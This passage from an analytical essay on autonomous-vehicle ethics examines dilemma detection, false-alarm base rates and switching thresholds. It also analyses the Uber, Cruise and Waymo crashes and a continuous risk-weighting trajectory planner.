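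|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Straight across | The AV begins to swerve, then hits the wall beyond the pavement | It completes the manoeuvre |
| 40 m | Straight across | It slows down but keeps moving until the path is clear | Much the same |
| 40 m | Diagonally | It crashes | It accelerates onto the pavement and avoids the crash |

In the 80-metre run, the AV began its manoeuvre without predicting how it would end. The oncoming car was travelling at 10 m/s. If the AV was travelling at about 4 m/s, the gap between them shrank by about 28 metres in two seconds, so a car further away than that could not yet conflict with the plan. The AV was already committed to the manoeuvre by the time the conflict appeared.

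The successful five-step run suggests that a way out existed when the AV started to swerve, so "no dilemma" was probably the right report at that point. The planner then eliminated that way out, so this was not simply a missed dilemma. Even with a detector that is correct in every cycle, the AV could still drive itself into a dilemma, because the detector only reports whether an escape exists, and the ordinary planner may not take it.

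In the diagonal run described earlier, the four-step planner stayed off the pavement because it hadn't predicted the crash. The run wasn't a dilemma under the collision definition, since mounting the pavement avoided the crash. It may have been one under the companion paper's wider definition, because mounting the pavement broke a traffic rule, and if so, the detector missed it.

Extending the horizon by one step helped the AV little when the car started at 40 metres and the pedestrian walked straight across. De Moura and colleagues remark that a human driver would perhaps stop and wait. Their AV needed a still longer horizon for its calculation to include the benefit of waiting.

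In the companion paper, Evans and colleagues raise the related problem that the action chosen in the deliberation stage may lead to a second dilemma. They require the AV to return to a safe state after breaking the traffic code, to prevent a further collision, but a planner that ends each branch at the first impact can't check for later collisions.

### When to switch

Since the detector can't be certain, its designers have to decide how probable a dilemma must be before the deliberation stage takes over. Let q be the probability that the AV is in a dilemma, given its sensor data. Let c_FN be the cost of a missed dilemma (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), each compared with the correct response. Staying with the ordinary planner costs q · c_FN on average, and switching costs (1 − q) · c_FP. Switching is better when

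q · c_FN > (1 − q) · c_FP

which rearranges to

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold is 0.5 if a missed dilemma and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.1 if a missed dilemma is nine times as bad. The probability q differs from p(s) in the section on detection because p(s) can be high even when an escape exists.

A missed dilemma sounds like the graver error, which would argue for a low threshold. But in a dilemma there is a collision whichever part of the planner is in control. Missing it costs only the difference between the crash that the ordinary planner causes, with harm h_ord, and the crash that the deliberation stage would have chosen, with harm h_min. A false alarm can cost a whole crash. If the stage would then cause the crash with harm h_min, and the ordinary planner would have found the safe action, the costs are

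c_FN = h_ord − h_min and c_FP = h_min

and the threshold simplifies to

q > h_min / h_ord

| Crash the stage would choose | Crash the ordinary planner would cause | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 (never switch) |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is reasonable. It's worth scraping a barrier to remove even a small chance of killing someone, but not causing a serious crash to avoid a slightly worse one that may never happen. A single fixed threshold can't produce both decisions. The planner would have to estimate the two crashes before deciding whether to switch, so it would have to start comparing harms before the detector had reported anything.

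In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues say that ethical criteria are needed when "an inevitable collision or risky maneuver" sets passengers' safety against someone else's. If "risky maneuver" is taken literally, ethical deliberation would begin well before a collision was certain.

### Rare dilemmas and common false alarms

Even a detector with a very low error rate can be wrong nearly every time it reports a dilemma. Suppose, with invented rates, that one planning cycle in 100 million is a real dilemma and that the detector raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 other cycles. On average, 100 million cycles will include one real dilemma and about 1,000 false alarms. If the detector catches the real one, only about 1 in 1,000 alarms will be correct.

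If each car made one plan per second, it would produce a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving and meet a real dilemma about once every 28,000 hours. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in 100 million plans.

The invented rate of dilemmas may well be too high. At an average of 30 mph, it comes to one dilemma every 830,000 miles. The hypothetical figure in the Freewheeling blog post was one every 12 billion miles, which would mean about 14 million false alarms for each real dilemma.

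By the formula above, an alarm that is correct once in a thousand times justifies switching only if the crash the stage would choose is less than a thousandth as bad as the crash it would prevent, which limits the chosen crash to little more than scratches. An alarm should therefore be one piece of evidence among others, and designers who let it trigger the switch alone would probably cause more harm than they prevented.

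### The argument of De Freitas and colleagues

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that such dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. They also hold that dilemmas are virtually impossible to perceive in real time, according to *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, Ludden's summary for general readers. Driving takes split-second reactions, and a driver brakes before she is conscious of a girl on a bicycle and a man on the shoulder.

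Ludden presents this as a fact about people. He grants that driverless cars have, at least in theory, faster reactions and more complete knowledge of their surroundings. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* reports an argument by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who see urgency as a critical difference between the trolley problem and the AV's situation. A human driver has to make a snap judgement about what should be done, while an AV's designers can decide that beforehand and leave only detection and calculation to the vehicle.

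These replies address human reflexes, but they don't refute the claim that dilemmas are hard to recognise. Limited computing time and base rates support that claim better than reaction times do. Because dilemmas are rare, even a detector that runs in a millisecond can raise a thousand false alarms for every dilemma it correctly identifies.

Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, add that an AV is unlikely to detect personal details, let alone someone's profession. The surveys leave out this difficulty. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* quotes the Moral Machine's researchers acknowledging that the characters in their scenarios were recognised with 100% certainty. The difficulty of detecting personal details is a good objection to valences based on age or status, but a weaker one to the detector, which needs only outlines and movements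 to test for a collision.

Their main practical claim is that programming AVs to anticipate forced choices between two deaths would not improve safety. Keeling, replying to a similar passage by De Freitas and colleagues, agrees that trolley cases won't help anyone build a vehicle that is better at avoiding harm. But he compares this complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver, because the cases are meant to help work out what the vehicle should aim at.

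That is a fair defence of thought experiments, but it doesn't justify the detector, which has to be judged as a component of a car. If the detector improves the outcome of one real dilemma but causes crashes in several of the thousand false alarms, De Freitas and colleagues are right about it.

Anthony and De Freitas leave one ethical choice in the software. They think designers may train AVs to prioritise detecting vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, over stationary objects like parked cars. If this leads the AV to treat a faint signal as a pedestrian, it will miss fewer people but brake or swerve more often for people who aren't there.

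### Looking further and expecting hidden people

De Moura and colleagues propose two ways to deal with the planner's limited horizon. The first is a risk check that would stop the AV from starting a manoeuvre it can't finish within one plan. The second is to search until a manoeuvre is complete, which would let the AV always start and end in a low-risk state. Either change might have prevented the crash in the 80-metre run. They also suggest sampling only the most probable next states to save time, but this would cause false alarms when it skipped the only way out and missed dilemmas when it skipped an unlikely collision.

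Predictions also become less reliable as the planner looks further ahead. A pedestrian who walks at 1 m/s can be anywhere within 2 metres of her present position after two seconds and within 4 metres after four. A planner that avoids that whole area will find fewer escape routes and report more dilemmas, while one that assumes she will follow a single path will miss some dilemmas.

No horizon helps with a person the sensors can't see. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* describes a narrow street where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the AV must hit either the pedestrian or an oncoming car. Had it been going more slowly, it could simply have braked. The planner can work out in advance how slow is slow enough. If someone could appear at a distance d, the AV takes a time t to react and it brakes at a rate b, it can stop in time when

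v · t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

With b at 8 m/s², these are the highest safe speeds:

| Distance at which someone could appear | Reaction time 0.5 s | Reaction time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 21 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 20 m | 52 km/h | 42 km/h |

Such a speed limit requires no dilemma detector and no ranking of victims. It does slow trips, because an AV would have to stay near walking or cycling speed along the whole of a street lined with parked vans, even though most of the vans have nobody behind them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith makes the general case for this approach in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015), arguing that an AV should drive carefully enough that dilemmas don't arise, or that it can mitigate them by stopping quickly.

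A planner can also represent uncertainty about its surroundings. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it with every observation. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes POMDPs as the most likely mathematical model for AVs and warns against treating their decisions as one-off dilemmas. In a POMDP, an AV approaching the van could assign a small probability to a hidden pedestrian and slow down until it had a better view. De Moura and colleagues cite several such planners, including one that decides on lane changes in real time, but their own method does not account for uncertain observations.

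### Braking first

An AV that may be in a dilemma could brake hard in its lane instead of choosing whom to hit. Smith proposes something close to this. He notes that emergency braking systems already detect objects that aren't there and miss objects that are, and he expects continuing uncertainty to frustrate any precise ethical rule. He would rather weight general rules, such as decelerating, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane, and accept that this will sometimes fail.

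A false alarm is much less harmful if the car responds by braking. If a needless stop has a penalty of 0.2, for discomfort and the risk that someone runs into the back of the AV, and a missed dilemma has a penalty of 5, the threshold is 0.2 / 5.2, or about 0.04, whereas under the deliberation stage it might be 0.67. But with the invented base rates, 0.04 is still far above the 1 in 1,001 chance that an alarm is correct. A car that stopped hard at every alarm would stop needlessly about every 28 hours.

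The fallback's second advantage is that it can start before the AV knows whom it might hit. Half a second of hard braking cuts the speed by 4 m/s while the deliberation stage is still calculating. But hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for steering, which makes a late swerve harder. Some crashes, such as the one with the bus that veers across the bridge, happen even if the AV has stopped.

### A second detector

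An independent monitor, with its own sensors and software, could check each report. How much it helps depends on how the designers combine the two detectors' outputs. Suppose each detector catches 90% of dilemmas and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 cycles, and their errors are independent.

| The AV switches when | Chance of catching a dilemma | False alarms in 100 million cycles |
|---|---|---|
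| One detector, working alone, reports a dilemma | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| Either of two reports one | 0.99 | 2,000 |
| Both report one | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Requiring both detectors to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses about twice as many dilemmas. Designers could use both rules, so that the vehicle brakes gently when either detector signals a dilemma but enters the deliberation stage only when both do.

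The figure of 0.01 depends almost entirely on the two detectors' errors being independent, which is hard to achieve. Detectors that pick up the same reflection, or use the same prediction of what a pedestrian will do, tend to fail together. If just 1% of one detector's false alarms also trigger the other, there will be 10 false alarms per real dilemma instead of 0.01. Requiring a single detector to repeat its detection in the next cycle has the same weakness, and it also takes one second.

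Recent research helps more with finding such failures in tests than with predicting them on the road, where a monitor in the vehicle would have to recognise them without knowing the true positions of the people and objects around it. *Mode Collapse Happens* finds such failures in prediction software, and *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* (2026) grades perception errors by criticality. A designer could use these grades to focus on errors that hide a person in the AV's only escape route, since an error about a car parked well off the road rarely changes what the dilemma detector reports.

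In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas and his co-authors also propose changing the premises of the dilemmas so that they test an AV's driving common sense as part of road-rules testing. Useful tests for a dilemma detector would include scenes with one inconspicuous way out, where the detector should report "no dilemma".

Developers can measure the false alarm rate in ordinary driving. If a detector runs for 300 million cycles without a false alarm, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100 million. At one cycle per second, that takes 83,000 hours, or 83 hours for each car in a fleet of 1,000. Missed dilemmas are much harder to count, because the same 83,000 hours would contain about three real dilemmas. Developers would have to estimate the rate of missed dilemmas mostly from simulations, where they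 also decide what the sensors fail to detect.

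## Road crashes in which the emergency logic failed

Nothing published suggests that the Uber and Cruise vehicles described below had an ethical deliberation stage. But both had software designed to recognise an emergency and switch to a special response, as the AVEthics planner does, and investigators have documented how it failed. Three questions apply to both crashes and to a 2026 collision involving a Waymo robotaxi: how the software classified the situation, whether a test for every action leading to a collision would have reported a dilemma, and whether earlier braking would have mattered more than any choice between victims.

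### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The safety operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

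The vehicle's data show what the software registered. The last column of the table gives the steady braking that would have stopped the SUV in time, estimated from the report's speeds and distances.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, out of the way | 2 m/s² |
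| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the way | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | 3 to 4 m/s² |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the way | 4 m/s² |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | 7 m/s² |
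| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's path | 9 m/s² |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to determine that she was walking across the road. The design also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had encountered pedestrians doing so.

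Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software then went through these steps:

1. For one second it suppressed braking, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning at this point. Uber called this "action suppression".
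2. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator took the wheel just before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph, but didn't brake until after the impact.

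Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB accepts that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable, but concludes that withholding emergency braking specifically when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous. The one-second delay alone used up about 19 of the SUV's last 22 metres before impact. A dilemma detector that waits a second for confirmation would have the same problem.

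For more than four seconds after the software first detected the woman, a test of every available action would have found no dilemma. The software predicted that she would stay out of the car's way, and even 1.5 seconds before impact it had a plan to steer round her. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked and the permitted braking was too weak to prevent the crash, so the test would probably have found a dilemma.

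Even then, the report that a collision was unavoidable might have been wrong. Police tests showed that the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, roughly what it needed to avoid hitting her. In practice, brakes take a moment to build up force, so it would probably still have hit her, but at low speed. Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s² made the collision look more inevitable than it was. The short list of actions in the AVEthics planner can have the same effect.

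A deliberation stage would have had only one person outside the vehicle to consider. Under a rule that minimised harm to her, it would have braked as hard as its list allowed. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph. On the American injury curve used earlier for pedestrians, that lowers the risk of an injury of grade 4 or higher from about two in three to one in six. Uber's second limit, which let braking build up by only 5 m/s² per second, would have removed most of this benefit, and the SUV would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The AVEthics list would have been no better, since its hardest braking is 1 m/s² and the SUV was already slowing at about that rate for a planned turn.

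Earlier braking would have made far more difference than any choice made just before impact. When the radar first detected the woman, a deceleration of less than 2 m/s² would have been enough to stop the vehicle in time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and its result for those three cases exceeds the system's stated capability. That capability was to reduce speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would have slowed the car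 from 43 mph to 15 mph at best. In a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard model of the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly, which supports the simulation's general conclusion.

Uber simulated the crash with newer software and said the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The company also removed the suppression, permitted hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let the braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so this doesn't show that false alarms would not have increased at the original speed.

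### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

The main account of the second crash is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), who used the report to analyse the crash, explains that it contains two documents. One, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, is mostly about what Cruise knew and what it told regulators. The other is a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Cruise also hired Exponent, so the investigation was external but less independent than the NTSB's.

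On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent reconstructed the sequence, measuring times from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
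| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when it is 6.55 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 | The car, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer slightly right. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop. |
| +3.8 | It has moved off again, and its traction control reacts to her body resisting the motion. |
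| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car in a fault state, which triggers an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's had recognised the pedestrian as a person by the time the Nissan hit her. It checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the Cruise car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. The Cruise car therefore kept accelerating gently after the Nissan hit her.

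Exponent calculated that a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, so the situation was not a dilemma before then. After that point, braking alone was not enough. Steering right might still have avoided contact, but Exponent's calculation doesn't cover steering. Any dilemma lasted less than 0.8 seconds, so it could have begun and ended between two of the AVEthics planner's tests, which are a second apart.

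Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation that the last chance to brake came more than two seconds after the Nissan's impact. Its finding that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is easier to accept, because Exponent assumed that a driver would take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent still listed as a contributing factor that the software did not anticipate she might enter the lane.

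Anticipating such a second impact matters in other crashes too. In August 2026, Dallas police said that a car had hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

### The emergency after the first impact

When the Cruise car stopped, a pedestrian was underneath it, which created a second emergency. The software had to classify the collision, because some collisions called for an emergency stop and others for pulling over to the outermost lane. It wrongly classified this one as a side collision and started to pull over, dragging her. Exponent identifies this error as the root cause of the dragging and attributes it partly to inaccurate tracking of the pedestrian's position.

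A second error was also necessary. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a suitable place to stop. The car moved off and reached 7.7 mph. The sensors briefly picked up the pedestrian's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because of the difference in wheel rotation, not because it had detected a person.

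A dilemma test would have correctly found no dilemma at this point, since the car could have avoided further harm by standing still. But this would not have helped her, because the software's model had no person under the car. Moving forward would also have seemed free of collisions, and the ordinary planner could have chosen it.

The AVEthics model also couldn't account for harm from moving off again, because it ends each branch at the first collision. In San Francisco, there was no choice between victims left to make after the impact. Keeping the brakes on would have prevented the dragging, but not the injuries from the two collisions.

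Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. A summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quotes the company's description of the defect, in which the car might try to pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary". This could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

Pulling over is still sensible after some collisions, for example when a car has only scraped another vehicle and is blocking fast traffic. But moving unnecessarily is a more serious error than staying put unnecessarily, because a moving car may drag a person, while a stationary one holds up traffic and may be hit. That is a strong reason to keep the car stationary until the software, or a person checking remotely, has established that nobody is underneath.

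The company's early account left out this second movement. On the night of the crash, its communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel found that the team didn't yet know this was wrong. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but failed to point it out in their first meetings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they had intended to mislead anyone, but it did not interview the regulators.

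### Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings, based on video from the school and the vehicle. The child got out of the fifth car in a queue at an intersection and crossed quickly between that car and the one in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately.

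Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* cites a slightly different account from NHTSA's documents, in which the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The agency is examining whether the vehicle was cautious enough, given the school and children nearby.

Waymo's claims go further than these findings. The company says its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to less than 6 mph before contact, in a statement reproduced in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports Waymo's claim that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB findings reported by Land Line support Waymo's account of the initial speed and the braking but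 give no impact speed.

If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph would mean that the human started braking about a quarter of a second later, which is plausible. But the comparison starts when the child appears, with both drivers in the same situation, so it doesn't answer NHTSA's question of whether the car should have been going more slowly beforehand.

If Waymo's account is right, the software registered the child correctly once she was visible. Before that, a test of all actions would have found no dilemma, because she wasn't yet in the software's model. Whether it would have found one afterwards depends on whether the car had room to swerve, which neither the reported findings nor Waymo's statement establishes. There was little time for a deliberation stage, since slowing from 17 to 6 mph at 8 m/s² takes about 0.6 seconds.

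On Waymo's figures, the car could have avoided the collision by travelling about 1 mph slower before it braked. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, in this case 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car braking from 15.9 mph, at the same point and with the same force, would have stopped before reaching the child. The published speeds are approximate, so the exact margin is uncertain.

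## A separate stage or continuous weighing of risk

In the Uber and Waymo crashes, braking slightly earlier or driving slightly slower would have helped more than any choice between victims. Yet the AVEthics design compares harms only when every available action leads to a collision, while the main alternative compares them continuously.

### The argument for a separate stage

Evans and colleagues supply the materials for the argument in their 2023 chapter. It has three premises and a conclusion:

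1. In ordinary driving, the AV can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once.
2. Ethical weights would distort its ordinary decisions.
3. In a dilemma, progress and distance from others no longer matter, because a collision follows whatever the AV does.
4. So the AV should use a different rule in dilemmas, and only there.

Premise 1 is true if a claim to safety is only a claim not to be hit, since an AV hits nobody on nearly every trip. But people also have an interest in not being put at risk, and a moving car can't reduce everyone's risk to zero. When an AV overtakes a cyclist, every extra 10 centimetres it leaves the cyclist brings it 10 centimetres closer to oncoming traffic. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, makes the same point about everyday braking and distance. Evans and colleagues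 partly accept this. They say it is common for a machine that protects one person to endanger another indirectly, but they expect this with vehicles only in abnormal conditions.

Premise 2 assumes that a planner without ethical weights is neutral. The 2020 planner had the same proximity cost for a cyclist and a lorry, although a collision would do the cyclist far more harm. A planner whose reward leaves out harm still affects how harm is distributed, but nobody has chosen that distribution. Evans and colleagues seem to have accepted this, since their 2023 reward includes valence weights in ordinary driving too. The premise is more convincing as a warning about particular weights. If an AV drove closer to adults than to children all day because of a ranking meant for emergencies, it would affect thousands of people in order to handle a few crashes.

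Premise 3 is the most convincing, since hardly anyone would want a few seconds of lost time to determine which pedestrian a car hits. But it only supports dropping progress from the calculation in a dilemma, which doesn't establish the conclusion that harm should be left out until a dilemma arises.

### Decisions in sequence

In her Brookings paper on trolley cases, the political scientist Heather Roff objects to treating an AV's decision as a single moment of choice. An AV decides repeatedly with incomplete information, and each action changes the probabilities of what comes next, whereas someone in a trolley case decides once and knows what will follow. She compares the AV's situation to being tired with a paper to finish. A nap is the best immediate choice, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early gives more sleep in total.

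She also argues that a learning system would need to train on trolley-like cases hundreds or thousands of times, and that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Roff thinks the ethical questions are about which objectives engineers choose and how they trade them off. Mirnig (2022), in *What's the Matter with Vehicle Automation Ethics?*, similarly argues that the problem posed by dilemmas isn't one of designing a vehicle's decision-making.

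Roff's first objection applies to only part of the AVEthics design. Its planner already chooses in sequence and passes predicted collisions back to earlier states, but it compares harms at only one point in the sequence. Her point about training doesn't apply, because the designers write the deliberation rule as a formula, though they still have to decide what the right answer is. Roff also admits that POMDPs, the models she expects AVs to use, are computationally inefficient, and that approximating them means giving up any guarantee of the best choice.

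### What happens at the switch

A separate stage can make the AV's behaviour change abruptly. Suppose an AV can either hit a barrier (harm 2) or steer for a gap where it may hit a pedestrian (harm 10); the numbers are invented. The ordinary planner penalises all collisions equally. The deliberation stage minimises expected harm and takes over when the lowest chance of a collision exceeds 0.4. The AV therefore steers for the gap when the chance of hitting the pedestrian is just below 0.4, but hits the barrier when that chance is just above 0.4.

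| Chance of hitting the pedestrian in the gap | With a separate stage | Minimising expected harm at all times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gap, expected harm 1 | Gap, expected harm 1 |
| 0.3 | Gap, expected harm 3 | Barrier, harm 2 |
| 0.39 | Gap, expected harm 3.9 | Barrier, harm 2 |
| 0.41 | Barrier, harm 2 | Barrier, harm 2 |

The continuous planner also switches options abruptly, at a probability of 0.2, but both options have an expected harm of 2 at that point, so a small error in the probability adds little expected harm. With the separate stage, an error of 0.02 around the threshold can almost double the expected harm, and between 0.2 and 0.4 the AV chooses the option with the higher expected harm.

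The continuous planner depends on the same sensors and predictions as a separate stage, and it can be just as wrong about where the pedestrian is. But no single estimate triggers a change of rule, so it avoids the frequent false alarms that come with trying to detect rare dilemmas.

### A planner that weighs risk all the time

The most developed alternative comes from Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, follow a European Commission expert group in treating dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. Their planner goes through four steps each time it plans:

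1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user, including the people in the AV.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity. One that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk can't be fully valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each candidate in the highest level that contains any.
4. It selects the candidate with the lowest cost.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, R = p · H, and the risk of a whole trajectory is the highest value along it. A neural network predicts each road user's path as a normal distribution around the most likely one, and the planner calculates p from that distribution. It calculates H from the logistic harm curve described earlier, which the Munich team fitted to American crash data using the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The curve depends on mass, speed, and the angle and area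 of impact, with separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles. It leaves out property damage, age and gender.

If at least one candidate is fully valid, the cost is

J_total = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility

Otherwise, only J_risk counts. The risk cost combines four principles, each with a weight w:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk over all n road users: Σ R_i / n.
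- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M, the maximin principle, is the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely: (max H_i)^γ, with γ at least 1.
- J_R, the responsibility principle, is Σ r_i · R_i. It reduces the weight of a person's risk if they are responsible for it, for example because they broke a traffic rule. The factor r_i is always below 1, so nobody's safety stops counting altogether.

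In an invented example, an AV is overtaking a cyclist while a car approaches. The table gives risks in thousandths. All weights are 1, nobody is responsible for the risk, and the greatest possible harm is the same throughout.

| Path | AV | Cyclist | Oncoming car | J_B | J_E | J_B + J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
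| Close to the car | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 3.67 |

A planner that minimised only the AV's own risk, or only the average risk, would pass close to the cyclist. Adding equality of risk moves the AV to the middle. None of these paths leads to a predicted collision, so AVEthics would never begin comparing harms.

The maximin term ignores probability. With γ at 1, a collision with a possible harm of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the cost even if its probability is one in a thousand and its risk is therefore only 0.0005. γ would have to be 10 to reduce the maximin term to about 0.001.

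A worse problem is that the responsibility term could lead the planner to favour raising a responsible person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say that giving J_B and J_R the same weight, w_B, stops the planner from ever trying to do this without any benefit. But the published formulas divide J_B by the number of road users and don't divide J_R. With four road users and an r_i of 0.5, the two terms together multiply that person's risk by w_B · (1/4 − 1/2), which is negative, so the cost falls as the risk rises. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would fix this. The paper also misprints the last term of the risk cost as J_B, so both errors may be slips of notation.

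### The test on 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were handmade to be dangerous. The researchers compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users didn't react to the AV.

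The comparison covered only the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because nearly all the others were close to zero. The ethical and selfish planners both considered risk, and both lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The AV's own risk was similar under the two, but the ethical planner reduced the risk to others more, especially to pedestrians and cyclists, who still bore more risk than people in vehicles. The evidence from actual collisions was weaker, because there were few of them and the total harm to third parties was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

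The results are mostly in charts, so it's hard to say how large the benefit is. The researchers used equal weights only as an example and set no general value for the maximum acceptable risk, which they want society to decide. TUM (2023), the university's press office, said road tests with a research vehicle would follow.

Critics have questioned both the principles and the risk estimates. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. The overtaking example has such a conflict, between the average and equality, which the weights settle without justifying the result.

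Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from the AV's perspective. They are right that it ignores how well others can predict the AV, for example when it is in a driver's blind spot. Its harm formula does give a cyclist and a lorry driver different values for the same crash, contrary to their claim that it ignores differences in severity. In their simulations, an AV that considered only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it took so much on itself.

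### Learning to drive within a risk limit

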